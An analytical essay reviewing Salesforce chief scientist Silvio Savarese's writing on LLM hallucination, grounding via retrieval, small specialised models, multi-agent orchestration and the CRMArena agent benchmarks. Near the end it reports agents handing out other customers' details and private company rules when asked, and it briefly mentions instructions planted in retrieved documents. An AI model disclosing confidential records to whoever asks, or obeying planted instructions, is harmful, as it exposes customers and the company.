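# Silvio Savarese on hallucination, accuracy and grounding in enterprise AI

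## 2023: Savarese's warning about confident errors, and grounding as the remedy

Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce, an American company that sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which holds businesses' sales and customer service records. Since early 2023 he has written about how large language models (LLMs) can state falsehoods as confidently as facts. LLMs are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers piece by piece, predicting what comes next. Researchers call their false or invented statements hallucinations. By August 2023 Savarese had settled on a remedy called grounding, which means tying the model's answer to supplied, trusted data, such as a company's own records.

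Savarese came to business software from computer vision and robotics. Salesforce's biography of him lists a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, a tenured post at Stanford, where he also directed the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research, and more than 350 published articles. In 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed him to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, as António Guterres noted in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* (2026). But he writes about trust in business AI as an executive of a company that sells it. Salesforce makes money from software that stores customer data and from AI products that use that data, so the claim that good AI depends on good company data helps Salesforce commercially, whatever its merits.

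### Why language models state falsehoods

Two and a half years after Savarese's first essay on hallucination, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave a fuller account of the causes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to two stages in a model's development.

During initial training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It picks up spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a person's birthday follows none. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

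Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into an inequality. Take all plausible statements and split them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then set a yes-or-no exam: half the statements come from true training text and half come at random from E, and the examinee has to mark each as valid or not. Any language model can sit this exam if we count it as voting "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|. The result is:

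error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the exam) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are off at that threshold, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. A model with no information gets about half the exam wrong, and the bound is close to 100 percent. This holds even if the training text contains no false sentences. Real training text contains plenty, and models repeat some of them.

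A related bound applies to facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong immediately after this stage. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. A company's refund period, like a birthday, probably appears rarely. It may also change after the training text's cutoff date. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) lists this cutoff among the basic reasons why fluent output can be wrong.

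Post-training, the further training that gives an existing model particular skills or behaviour, should teach it to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests encourage guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help a model's score. Only one of the ten influential tests they examined gave any credit for declining to answer.

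The effect is easy to see on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument for *Nature*. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 percent of the questions and got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini above GPT-5-mini. When the researchers added a line telling both models to guess freely, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent, because some of the guesses it had withheld were correct.

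One part of this account is better supported than the other. The inequality is a theorem about models before post-training, while the claim that leaderboards make hallucination persist is an argument about incentives. The experiments demonstrate that accuracy scores make a cautious model look worse, and it is plausible, though harder to prove, that developers respond by building less cautious ones. OpenAI's summary for lay readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), rejected the idea that hallucination is inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. Models differ widely in how often they do. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) asked 57 models about 200 microbes with made-up names and allowed "NA" as an answer. The share of invented classifications ranged from 0.5 percent to 92 percent, depending on the model.

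### The February 2023 essay

Savarese published *Building Generative AI We Can Trust* on Salesforce's website on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He called the problem "confident failure", without using the word "hallucination", and thought it might be an entirely new kind of failure. He wrote that the professional tone of generative AI models makes their good answers more impressive and their errors "downright dangerous", because even experts fall for them.

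His evidence was a study by Gao, Howard and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and later in a journal as *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors* (2023). The researchers took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals, gave ChatGPT their titles and the journals' names, and had it write 50 new abstracts. Reviewers then judged a mixture of real and generated abstracts. They mistook 32 percent of ChatGPT's abstracts (16 of 50) for real ones and 14 percent of the real ones (7 of 50) for ChatGPT's.

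Savarese reported both figures correctly, but the study supports his point less well than it seems to. The "expert reviewers" were four members of the research team who knew that a machine had written some of the abstracts. This would have made them more suspicious than an ordinary reader, so the 32 percent may well be too low. More importantly, they were asked to judge who wrote the text, not to catch false statements, which they could hardly have done from an abstract alone. ChatGPT's data, all of it invented, is more directly relevant to "confident failure". Its patient numbers were roughly the right size for each topic, with large groups for hypertension and small ones for rare diseases, so a reader who checked whether they looked reasonable would have found nothing wrong.

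Savarese turned to cognitive science for an explanation. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional linguistic competence is the use of language in the world, which draws on knowledge, reasoning and social sense. The two abilities are separable in people. Some patients who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess and do arithmetic, and the brain's language areas show little or no activity when healthy people do arithmetic.

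Savarese described LLMs as "masters of language, but only language", with prose "entirely divorced" from what its sentences mean. That goes further than the research he cited, at least as it now stands. In their revised 2024 text, Mahowald and colleagues call functional competence patchy, but they say that models do acquire non-linguistic abilities from text because people put so much of what they know into words. "Only language" is also hard to reconcile with later results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 71 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly when Kalai and colleagues ran it in February 2026, which requires factual knowledge as well as grammar.

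The narrower claim, that fluent writing is no evidence of accurate content, has held up much better. On the statistical account, this is because training is best at capturing the patterns that make a sentence read well and worst at capturing one-off facts.

The rest of the essay is about what to do. Savarese held that people must stay involved in every use, but to different degrees and at different points:

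- An editor checks the facts in marketing copy and refines it before anyone uses it.
- Someone with no design training, looking at an AI-made advertising banner, may only need to accept or reject it.
- An IT administrator can leave routine code to the model, such as a script that sorts log files and deletes old ones, and keep the novel logic for himself.

The last example is riskier than he made it sound, since a script that deletes the wrong files does real damage. He also wanted AI output to come with a confidence value, "the degree to which the model believes its output is correct", so that people could check low-scoring material more closely. He wanted it to include an explanation of how the system arrived at its output, or a citation of its sources, as well. And he presented Salesforce's practice of choosing training data for relevance to its customers' needs, as well as for scale, as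 a way to get more trustworthy results.

### From training data to grounding

Savarese proposed giving the model a company's own records when it answers in an interview that Salesforce (2023) published on 16 August, *Chief Scientist for Salesforce AI Offers a Glimpse into the Future of Generative AI*. The February essay had not proposed this. Asked how the company's principles shaped its work, he named "guardrails like grounding in customer data", which help to prevent hallucinations "by using trusted data sources". He gave grounding one sentence in describing what Salesforce called its AI Trust Layer, then moved on to privacy and security.

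The idea fits the causes well. If a model is bad at recalling facts that it saw once or never, one can stop asking it to recall them and hand it the text instead. For a single customer, grounding may mean no more than copying a record into the prompt. For a large collection of documents the usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): searching the collection for relevant passages and giving them to the model to answer from. Savarese did not describe the procedure in the interview, but a typical system works like this:

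1. Splitting. Software cuts each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. A careless cut can part a rule from its exception, or from the heading that says which year it applies to.
2. Indexing. A separate, smaller model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the numbers alongside the text, its source and, if someone recorded it, its date.
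3. Search. The system converts the user's question into numbers in the same way, compares them with those of every passage and picks the closest few. Many systems also match keywords.
4. Adding passages to the prompt. The software places the chosen passages in front of the model together with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them alone and to say so if they don't contain the answer.
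5. Answering. The model writes its reply by prediction, as it always does. The passages make the right words far more likely. They don't force the model to use them.
6. Citing. The model marks which passage it relied on for each statement, and the software turns the mark into a link.

Kalai and colleagues accept that RAG reduces hallucination, citing several studies, but they have two reservations. A model that has learned to guess will still be inclined to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Some errors also contradict text that is already in the prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

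### An expired refund policy

Suppose a shop has cut its refund period from 60 days to 30. It published the new policy but forgot to remove the old one from the collection its AI system searches. A customer who bought a coat 45 days ago asks how long she has to get a refund. The search returns the old page because its title, "How long do I have to get a refund?", closely matches her question, while the new policy is part of a longer document on terms of sale. The model answers that she has 60 days and links to the old page, where she clicks through and finds the same figure.

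The answer is false, even though it has passed every check that Savarese had proposed to help users. Researchers call an answer faithful if the supplied passages support it, as they do here. Whether it is true depends on the facts, which the passages may get wrong, so an answer can be both faithful and true, only one of the two, or neither.

| Passage the model receives | Model's answer | Faithful? | True? |
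|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (30 days) | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Expired policy (60 days) | 60 days | Yes | No |
| Current policy (30 days) | 60 days | No | No |
| Expired policy (60 days) | 30 days | No | Yes |

The answer in the bottom row is possible if the model learned the new policy in training or guessed a common refund period. A faithfulness test would fail that answer and pass the one that misled the customer.

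The example can go wrong in three places, and each needs a different fix. In the story as told, the error starts in the data, because nobody withdrew the old page or marked it as expired. If the pages carried dates, a search rule that prefers the latest version would still have returned the right one. A search that goes by similarity of meaning has no basis for preferring it, since both pages are about the same thing. The model is at fault only when it receives the current policy and answers 60 days anyway, or receives both versions and picks one without mentioning the conflict. Training a model to stick to its passages, which Savarese's laboratory took up in 2024, helps with the model's errors. It would not help the customer with the coat, and would make the wrong answer slightly more likely in her case, because the passage the model received was out of date.

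Savarese's August sentence therefore depends almost entirely on the word "trusted". Grounding makes answers depend on a company's own records instead of what the model absorbed from the internet. The company can't do much about what the model absorbed, but it can keep its records right, current and findable. That is a real gain, and probably the best argument for his position. But a company with badly kept documents gets badly grounded answers with links attached. The stakes are higher if the system is an agent, which takes actions as well as writing text, because an agent reading the expired page could pay out the refund. Savarese forecast in the same interview that AI would soon detect and solve problems without a prompt.

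### Whether to believe a model's confidence

Savarese also wanted AI output to include a confidence value as standard. This value is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the answers a model marks as 90 percent certain are right. Kalai and colleagues point out that models tend to be well calibrated straight after initial training, and that post-training can reduce this calibration. As an illustration, they reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions.

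Finished models have shown poor calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields, no model scored as much as 30 percent in mid-2025, and most had calibration errors above 70 percent, meaning they were usually confident even though they were usually wrong. The exam was designed to defeat the best models, so this is close to a worst case, and newer models may do better.

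The 2026 *Nature* paper includes a test on more ordinary material, the SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told each model how much credit it would get for declining to answer. At the two strictest settings, declining earned 75 or 90 percent of the credit for a right answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each error. A model should answer at those settings only if it is more than 75 or 90 percent likely to be right. All four declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At both settings, all four scored below zero on the scale with penalties, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. With a penalty of 3 points, a negative score means that fewer than three in four of the answers a model gave were right.

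The researchers also had each model answer every question twice and kept the answer only if the two agreed. This cruder test worked better than the models' own judgement. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 percent of the questions to about 14 percent, but also cut its right answers from 49 to 42 percent. A business deciding which answers to send to a human reviewer could reasonably start with this test, though it requires running the model more than once.

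It wouldn't catch the refund error, however. Both attempts would read the same expired page, and both would say 60 days.

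## Late 2023 and 2024: the case for smaller, specialised models and curated data

From about the end of 2023, Savarese argued that a small model would do for most business tasks. He made the case in an essay on Salesforce's website, *The Ever-Growing Power of Small Models*, and in an interview, Salesforce's *AI Balancing Act*, which the company published on 15 April 2024. The essay is undated, but in it he calls Stanford's index of how open AI developers are "recently published". Stanford released the first edition in October 2023, so he probably wrote the essay in late 2023 or early 2024. Some passages in the two pieces match almost word for word.

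"Small" refers to a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Savarese's examples had about 7 billion, while the largest models had hundreds of billions. His argument runs as follows:

- Skill in one domain, such as answering IT questions, is largely independent of skill across many unrelated ones.
- A narrow task therefore needs fewer parameters, and a model with fewer parameters is cheaper and faster to run.
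- Small models suit small datasets, which a company can inspect, document and own.
- Small models are easier to fine-tune (to train further on examples of one task), and they have less room for unexpected behaviour.
- When one small model isn't enough, a company can connect several, each with its own speciality. He called this orchestration.

Savarese also conceded that large models have advantages. He wrote that small models are "ill-equipped to compete" on breadth, and that adding parameters had so far kept improving models despite repeated warnings of diminishing returns. When the interviewer asked whether small models outperform large ones, he answered "Not all the time, no." He said large models are generally more flexible, and that sometimes a company can't avoid more scale.

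The argument mixes claims about cost and transparency with a claim about accuracy. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, and the claim about cost is by far the easiest to accept.

### Cost

Savarese explained that each parameter adds a little arithmetic for every token, or word fragment, that a model processes. The usual rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

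If a customer's question, the passages attached to it and the answer total 2,500 tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 35 trillion operations to process them, and one with 70 billion needs about 350 trillion. This tenfold difference is significant for a company that answers a million questions a day.

In newer designs, the cost of running a model depends less on its size. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, has about 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion per token, so it takes a lot of space to store but is fairly cheap to run.

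Some of Savarese's supporting figures are weaker than the principle. In the interview he mentioned that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but OpenAI paid that and spreads the cost over all its customers. A business has to compare the price of querying a large model with the cost of tuning and running its own small one. In the essay he said that small models, efficient hardware and low-carbon data centres had together cut Salesforce's AI emissions by 68.8 percent, or 105 tons, compared with the global average, but this doesn't show how much model size contributed. The saving is also tiny for a company like Salesforce, at roughly what seven Americans emit in a year.

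### Accuracy on narrow tasks

Savarese's main example was CodeGen 2.5, a model for writing computer code that Nijkamp and Hayashi (2023) introduced on 6 July 2023 in *CodeGen2.5*. He said it performed on a par with models "literally twice its size". It has 7 billion parameters, so the models he compared it with had about 15 billion and were also small. The comparison reflects well on Salesforce's training methods, but it is little evidence of how CodeGen 2.5 compares with the models he was arguing against, which had hundreds of billions of parameters.

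His other example, XGen 7B, is harder to accept. Savarese said that it "consistently" exceeded larger models, whereas Salesforce's June 2023 announcement had claimed comparable or better results against open models of similar size. In the essay he credited the model's success to better pretraining and data curation, but in the interview he credited "better grounding strategies" and better embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to compare passages. Grounding and embeddings are part of the system around a model, so if they made the difference, they would presumably help a large model as well.

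Salesforce's xLAM models, which appeared in mid-2024, are a better example. They do one narrow job, function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formed command for another piece of software. The researchers built a pipeline called APIGen to generate training examples that a computer could verify. VentureBeat reported that the xLAM model with 7 billion parameters beat several versions of GPT-4 on the Berkeley Function-Calling Benchmark, and the one with 1 billion beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. These results matched what Savarese had predicted for a well-defined task with carefully chosen data. It helped that a program can check function calls, since most answers to customers are harder to verify.

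In both pieces he also said that small models "often" perform about as well as large ones at knowledge retrieval, technical support and answering customers' questions. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) allows a partial check of this claim, because it reports the accuracy of several models on questions that came with retrieved passages. The models include the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and SFT-8B, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model.

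| Question set | Llama 3, 8 billion | SFT-8B | Llama 3, 70 billion | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 18.2% | 5.4% | 28.7% | 32.0% |
| Natural Questions | 40.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| TriviaQA | 60.2% | 26.3% | 66.6% | 72.3% |
| WebQSP | 60.4% | 33.6% | 42.1% | 71.7% |

The larger Llama beat the smaller one on three sets but lost badly on the fourth, so the larger model wasn't always better. But GPT-4o beat the small Llama by 11 to 15 points on every set, so those two weren't close. Both Llamas are general models, and Savarese was mostly defending specialised ones. The fine-tuned model should have been closer to what he meant, but it did worst of all. Fine-tuning worked very well for xLAM, so one bad training recipe doesn't discredit it, but a company that fine-tunes a small model can make it worse.

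I would put the weak point of his argument in the word "narrow".

Answering a customer's message often takes a wider range of abilities than it seems to. The shopper with the coat might write in Portuguese, get the date of purchase wrong and also ask about a double charge on her card. The tasks given to models also become broader over time. CodeGen 2.5 helped developers write, understand and debug code, while in current tests a model must find and repair a fault somewhere in a large project, which takes the flexibility that Savarese acknowledged large models have.

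Sean Goedecke, who blogs about AI, thinks demand keeps moving this way. He writes that small models have overtaken GPT-3.5 but remain "mostly toys" or parts of larger systems, because the big laboratories' models give much better results. This is a commentator's impression, and the xLAM result is an exception. Salesforce has kept building small models, including the later xGen-small, which it presented as a way to get good performance on long documents at a low and predictable cost.

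### Data that a company can inspect

In the interview, Savarese called it "a simple, intuitive fact" that smaller models learn from smaller datasets, but this does not hold for his own example, XGen-7B. Salesforce says it trained those models on up to 1.5 trillion tokens. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model behind the scaling law he mentions in the essay, had ten times as many parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion. Developers often make a small model good by training it on far more text than its size would seem to require.

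The claim makes more sense for fine-tuning. A company can choose a few thousand of its own support conversations, check them, record where they came from and tune a model on them. But it could tune a large model on the same conversations, at greater expense, and in either case the model has already been trained on other text. Outsiders' ability to examine that text depends mainly on whether the developer publishes it. Savarese was right that the makers of large models often disclose little, but they could disclose more without making their models smaller.

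He went further and called scaling down "one of the best ways to ensure AI outputs are reliable". His stated reason was documentation, which helps people trace errors but does much less to prevent them. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* cites a 2024 finding by Stolfo that unfaithful answers are common across model sizes.

 If that finding holds generally, choosing a smaller model won't by itself make answers stick to the supplied passages.

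OpenAI's lay summary of its hallucination research supports Savarese on one point. A small model with no ability in Māori can simply state that when given a question in the language, while a model with limited ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Having less knowledge can therefore make a model's limits easier for it to detect, provided that the developer has trained it to report them.

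### SFR-RAG

In September 2024 Savarese's laboratory combined grounding and specialisation in SFR-RAG, a model with 9 billion parameters for the answering step of retrieval-augmented generation. Savarese co-wrote the paper that introduced it, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2024), *SFR-RAG*.

Salesforce's *Building Contextually Faithful RAG Applications with SFR-RAG* describes training the model to extract exact facts, tell relevant passages from distracting ones, combine several passages to reach an answer and cite its sources. The training also aimed to make it decline when the passages didn't contain the answer and detect when they contradicted each other.

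The researchers also changed the conversation format. Most models use three roles: the developer's instructions, the user and the assistant. Retrieved documents and intermediate reasoning usually go in the assistant's turn, where software has to find them by keyword. SFR-RAG gives each its own role, "Observation" for the documents and "Thought" for the reasoning. Developers can then hide internal steps from users. They can also train the model on its own replies without training it to imitate the documents, and can more easily teach it to resist malicious instructions planted in a document.

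To test the model, the laboratory assembled ContextualBench from seven existing sets of questions. SFR-RAG had the highest average score, ahead of GPT-4o, and the best result on three of the seven sets. Its biggest lead was on 2WikiHopQA, where a model has to connect facts from different passages. It also beat Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, Command-R+, on almost every set. These results show a specialised model matching or beating much larger general models of its time at reading supplied passages.

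The laboratory also ran FaithEval, a test that Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) built to measure whether a model stays faithful to a passage even if it says "the moon is made of marshmallows". SFR-RAG scored higher than its rivals in all three categories: passages with altered facts, passages without the answer and passages that conflict. Salesforce concluded that the model was "less prone to hallucination". The scores support that conclusion as far as faithfulness to the passage is concerned, but a model would also score well in the altered-facts category for telling the shopper that she has 60 days. The conflict category is more useful to her, because a model trained this way should point out the disagreement if the search returned both refund policies.

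The same laboratory built SFR-RAG, assembled ContextualBench and wrote FaithEval, with several researchers working on more than one of them, which is another reason for caution. Both tests supply the passages, so neither measures how well a complete system searches. Training for faithfulness can also have a drawback. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that existing methods raise the risk that a model misinterprets what it reads. The notes in SFR-RAG's repository refer to Google's terms for Gemma, a family of open models, which suggests that Salesforce started from a general model whose training data it had neither chosen nor owned.

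Salesforce released the research materials for research use only. It said customers would get access to the model "soon", with the standard warning that unreleased services might never become available.

### Combining several models

Savarese imagined orchestration as a team of models, in which one finds information, another deals with users and a third writes content and reports. He thought small models were "arguably a more natural choice" for this because a specialised model's role is easier to define and check.

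Researchers from Savarese's laboratory have since tested a related idea. Prathyusha Jwalapuram, Hehai Lin and colleagues studied automatically designed teams of agents in a paper that Salesforce (2026) lists for NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Savarese is not an author. The researchers tested six systems that choose the agents' roles and how they interact, comparing each with a single model that works through a question several times and takes its most common answer. This method is similar to the ask-twice test that Kalai and colleagues used.

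The automatic teams mostly did worse than a single model. On BrowseComp-Plus, where a model has to piece together answers from a fixed collection of documents, GPT-5 working alone scored 83.9 percent for $67. The six teams, also running on GPT-5, scored between 67.6 and 81.6 percent, and the most expensive cost $1,370. Salesforce summarised the results by saying that such systems cost up to ten times more "without outperforming" a single agent. That is a little too strong, because five of the six GPT-5 teams scored above the single model's 33.9 percent on very hard mathematics questions. The best reached 38.2 percent, at about eleven times the cost.

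The researchers then found that GPT-5 agents in one system agreed immediately in more than 90 percent of cases, so they had nothing to discuss. Telling agents to act as a physicist, a chemist and a biologist worked no better than calling them all assistants. In another system, the agent that picked the final answer favoured the answers that came first in its prompt. It seldom chose the later ones, which the company running the system would also have paid for. A third system designed 14 workflows, half of which amounted to asking the same question three times and combining the answers.

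Human-designed teams of agents can do much better. The researchers wrote 588 puzzles that split naturally into parts. Each gives share prices and the trades of two to six investors, and the task is to find which investor could have met a profit target with the earliest or latest trade. In the human-designed system, one agent identifies the question, others find the relevant trades and prices, and others do the calculations for each investor separately. An ordinary computer program passes the work between them and makes the final comparison.

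| Model | Alone, several attempts | Human-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.1% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% |

The team cost only slightly more than the single model with GPT-5 ($555 against $478) and about a third as much with gpt-oss-120b. But the researchers designed the puzzles to reward this division of labour and then built a team to fit them. Some of the gain may also come from the ordinary program, which doesn't lose track of investors or compare dates wrongly.

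These results count against the hope that companies can get the benefits of scale by connecting models and letting software work out the arrangement. They also cast doubt on the idea that weak models become strong when combined. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the team of agents that took GPT-5 close to a perfect score, because it kept making mistakes in finding and calculating figures. The researchers concluded that each agent needs basic competence before combining agents helps.

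The experiment counts against only part of Savarese's own version. He described people giving each model a defined job, which is closer to the human-designed team than to the automatic ones. He also had separately trained specialists in mind, whereas every agent in these teams ran on the same general model with different instructions, so the experiment didn't test a team of small specialists. Anyone who builds such a team will still have to justify the added complexity and running cost. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also identifies both as drawbacks of multi-agent systems.

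Another paper on Salesforce's NeurIPS list, by Wenzhi Fang, Liangqi Yuan and colleagues, supports a more modest use of orchestration. Their controller divides work among different models and sends an answer back for improvement when it isn't good enough. On seven reasoning tests, it came close to the strongest model's performance while using that model for fewer than a quarter of the calls. This could save a company a lot of money, but it would still need the strongest model for some calls.

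## 2025: errors in front of customers, and tests of agents and citations

By 2025 Savarese was writing less about single false statements and more about how hard it is to predict when a model will fail. Many of his 2023 examples had a person checking the model's work, but now he was writing about agents that talk to customers directly. He called this unpredictability "jagged intelligence" and the goal "Enterprise General Intelligence", or EGI.

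### Jagged intelligence and EGI

Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* acknowledges that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" for models that do hard tasks well but fail at some easy ones. Savarese's example was a model that can beat a chess grandmaster but can't finish a child's puzzle.

Savarese's laboratory wrote SIMPLE, a set of 225 reasoning questions, to measure jaggedness. One of them alters the old puzzle about a man taking a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river. His boat usually has room for only one of them at a time, but here it has room for all three, so he can cross once. Two leading reasoning models still gave the usual seven-trip answer. A question qualified for the set if at least 10 percent of high-school students could be expected to solve it, though most are easier than that. Salesforce also found that reasoning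 models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did about 30 percent better than earlier ones, so jaggedness was already shrinking when Savarese took up the term.

He introduced EGI in a first-person Salesforce article, *How Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) Will Form a New Business Imperative*. EGI means business AI that "excels in both capability and consistency". He compared AI systems to three kinds of athlete. A "Prodigy" is capable but erratic, a "Workhorse" is dependable but limited, and a "Champion" is both capable and dependable. A capable but inconsistent system, he wrote, "would be useless for enterprise applications". That claim is too strong, because an erratic model can still save time if an editor checks its drafts, as he had recommended in 2023. Salesforce calls EGI a measurable goal, but neither the company nor Savarese said what score would count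 as reaching it.

### What a wrong answer costs

Savarese wrote on 1 May 2025, in Salesforce's *From Hype to Trust*, that a mistake by a business agent can mean "missed revenue, broken processes, and damaged customer relationships", and that any of these can be catastrophic. *Less Hallucinations, More Trust*, an unsigned Salesforce article, adds lost trust and possible financial or compliance consequences.

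In July, Savarese went further in *In AI we trust?* (2025), a sponsored post on the technology news site GeekWire, writing that in business "the tolerance for error disappears". Later in the post he wrote that an agent recommending products can be wrong more often than one assessing loan applications. The second statement is more useful, because every system makes errors and a company has to decide how many it can accept for each task.

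None of these articles describes a real case, but a well-known one involves Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

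The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read that page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. So a link to a source may not protect a company if the answer is wrong. The case is limited evidence about LLMs, because the conversation predates ChatGPT and the airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

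### The 79 percent figure

Salesforce also wrote that newer AI systems hallucinate more than older ones, "at rates as high as 79% in some tests", and credited *The New York Times*. The newspaper took the number from OpenAI's April 2025 system card, a technical report on its models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 79 percent for o4-mini, 51 percent for o3 and 44 percent for the older o1 on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues later used.

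OpenAI ran the test without giving the models web browsing or documents. The 79 percent therefore describes a small model answering obscure questions from memory, which grounding is meant to avoid. It supports giving models documents, but it is a poor estimate of how often a customer-service agent with access to company records would be wrong. The trend also didn't last. GPT-5-mini later got far fewer of the same questions wrong because it declined to answer most of them.

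### What 95 percent accuracy means

An agent that answers 95 percent of customers correctly would give 500 wrong answers in 10,000 chats. If each one cost as much as Air Canada's wrong answer did, the total would be about C$325,000, though most would cost much less.

Now suppose the agent has to do the same task eight times, with a 95 percent chance of success each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is:

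0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

So the agent gets all eight right only about 66 percent of the time. To raise that to 95 percent, it would need to be about 99.4 percent accurate on each attempt.

The assumption of independence matters a lot here. A second agent that always succeeds on 95 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest would also have 95 percent accuracy and give 500 wrong answers in 10,000 chats. But if it repeated a randomly chosen task eight times, all eight attempts would succeed 95 percent of the time. The first agent is inconsistent from one attempt to the next, while the second is jagged. Savarese used "consistency" for both, although they need different remedies. Asking twice and comparing the answers catches many of the first agent's errors but none of the second's. The second agent's errors are easier to prevent once someone has found them, because the company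 can send those tasks to a person.

Real agents show a mixture of the two. *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o ten times on each customer-service task and calculated the chance that several attempts in a row would all succeed. That chance fell steadily as the number of attempts grew, at nearly the same rate for all three ways of running the agent.

### CRMArena and CRMArena-Pro

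CRMArena, which Savarese co-wrote, was his main evidence that agents weren't ready for business. The researchers used GPT-4o to invent the records of a shoe company and loaded them into a real Salesforce system. They wrote 1,170 queries covering nine tasks, such as choosing an employee to handle a new complaint or finding the most common fault in a product. Ten people who use Salesforce daily tried the system, and nine rated it realistic or very realistic.

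The best agent, running on OpenAI's o1, completed 57.7 percent of the work when it wrote its own database queries and 64.3 percent when the researchers gave it 27 ready-made functions. Savarese reported that agents succeeded "less than 65% of the time at function-calling", but the 64.3 percent is the agent's overall score on the tasks, not the share of function calls it made correctly.

The average also hides the jaggedness he was describing. With the ready-made functions, o1 found the most common product fault 99.2 percent of the time, but it scored only 24.6 percent at judging whether an employee had broken company policy. The right answer was "None" in 30 percent of the policy cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored higher.

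Savarese also co-wrote the larger sequel, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). It has 19 tasks in sales, service and price quotation, set at two invented companies, one that sells to businesses and one that sells to consumers. In half of the experiments, the agent receives the whole request in one message. In the rest, another model plays a customer who reveals the details gradually, so the agent has to ask for what it needs.

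In the headline result, success fell from about 58 percent with one message to about 35 percent in conversation, but those two numbers come from different companies. The success rate of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 54.1 to 35.1 percent at the company selling to businesses and from 58.3 to 30.0 percent at the one selling to consumers, so the fall at the second company was larger than the headline figures suggest. The researchers read 20 of the model's failed conversations and found that in nine of them it hadn't obtained all the information it needed. In his GeekWire post, Savarese described the two results as success on "simple" and "more complex" tasks, but the difference was in how the customer supplied the information.

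The paper's most worrying result concerns confidentiality. The researchers asked the agents for other customers' details, internal figures and private company rules, which they should have refused to give. Under the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3 percent of these requests. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to protect confidential information raised its refusals from 0.4 to 24.2 percent in the single-message test for the business seller, but lowered its success on ordinary customer questions from 38.8 to 33.1 percent. GPT-4o mini did best with the added instruction, refusing 62.9 percent. It would be more sensible for a company to restrict which records an agent can open than to rely on the model to refuse.

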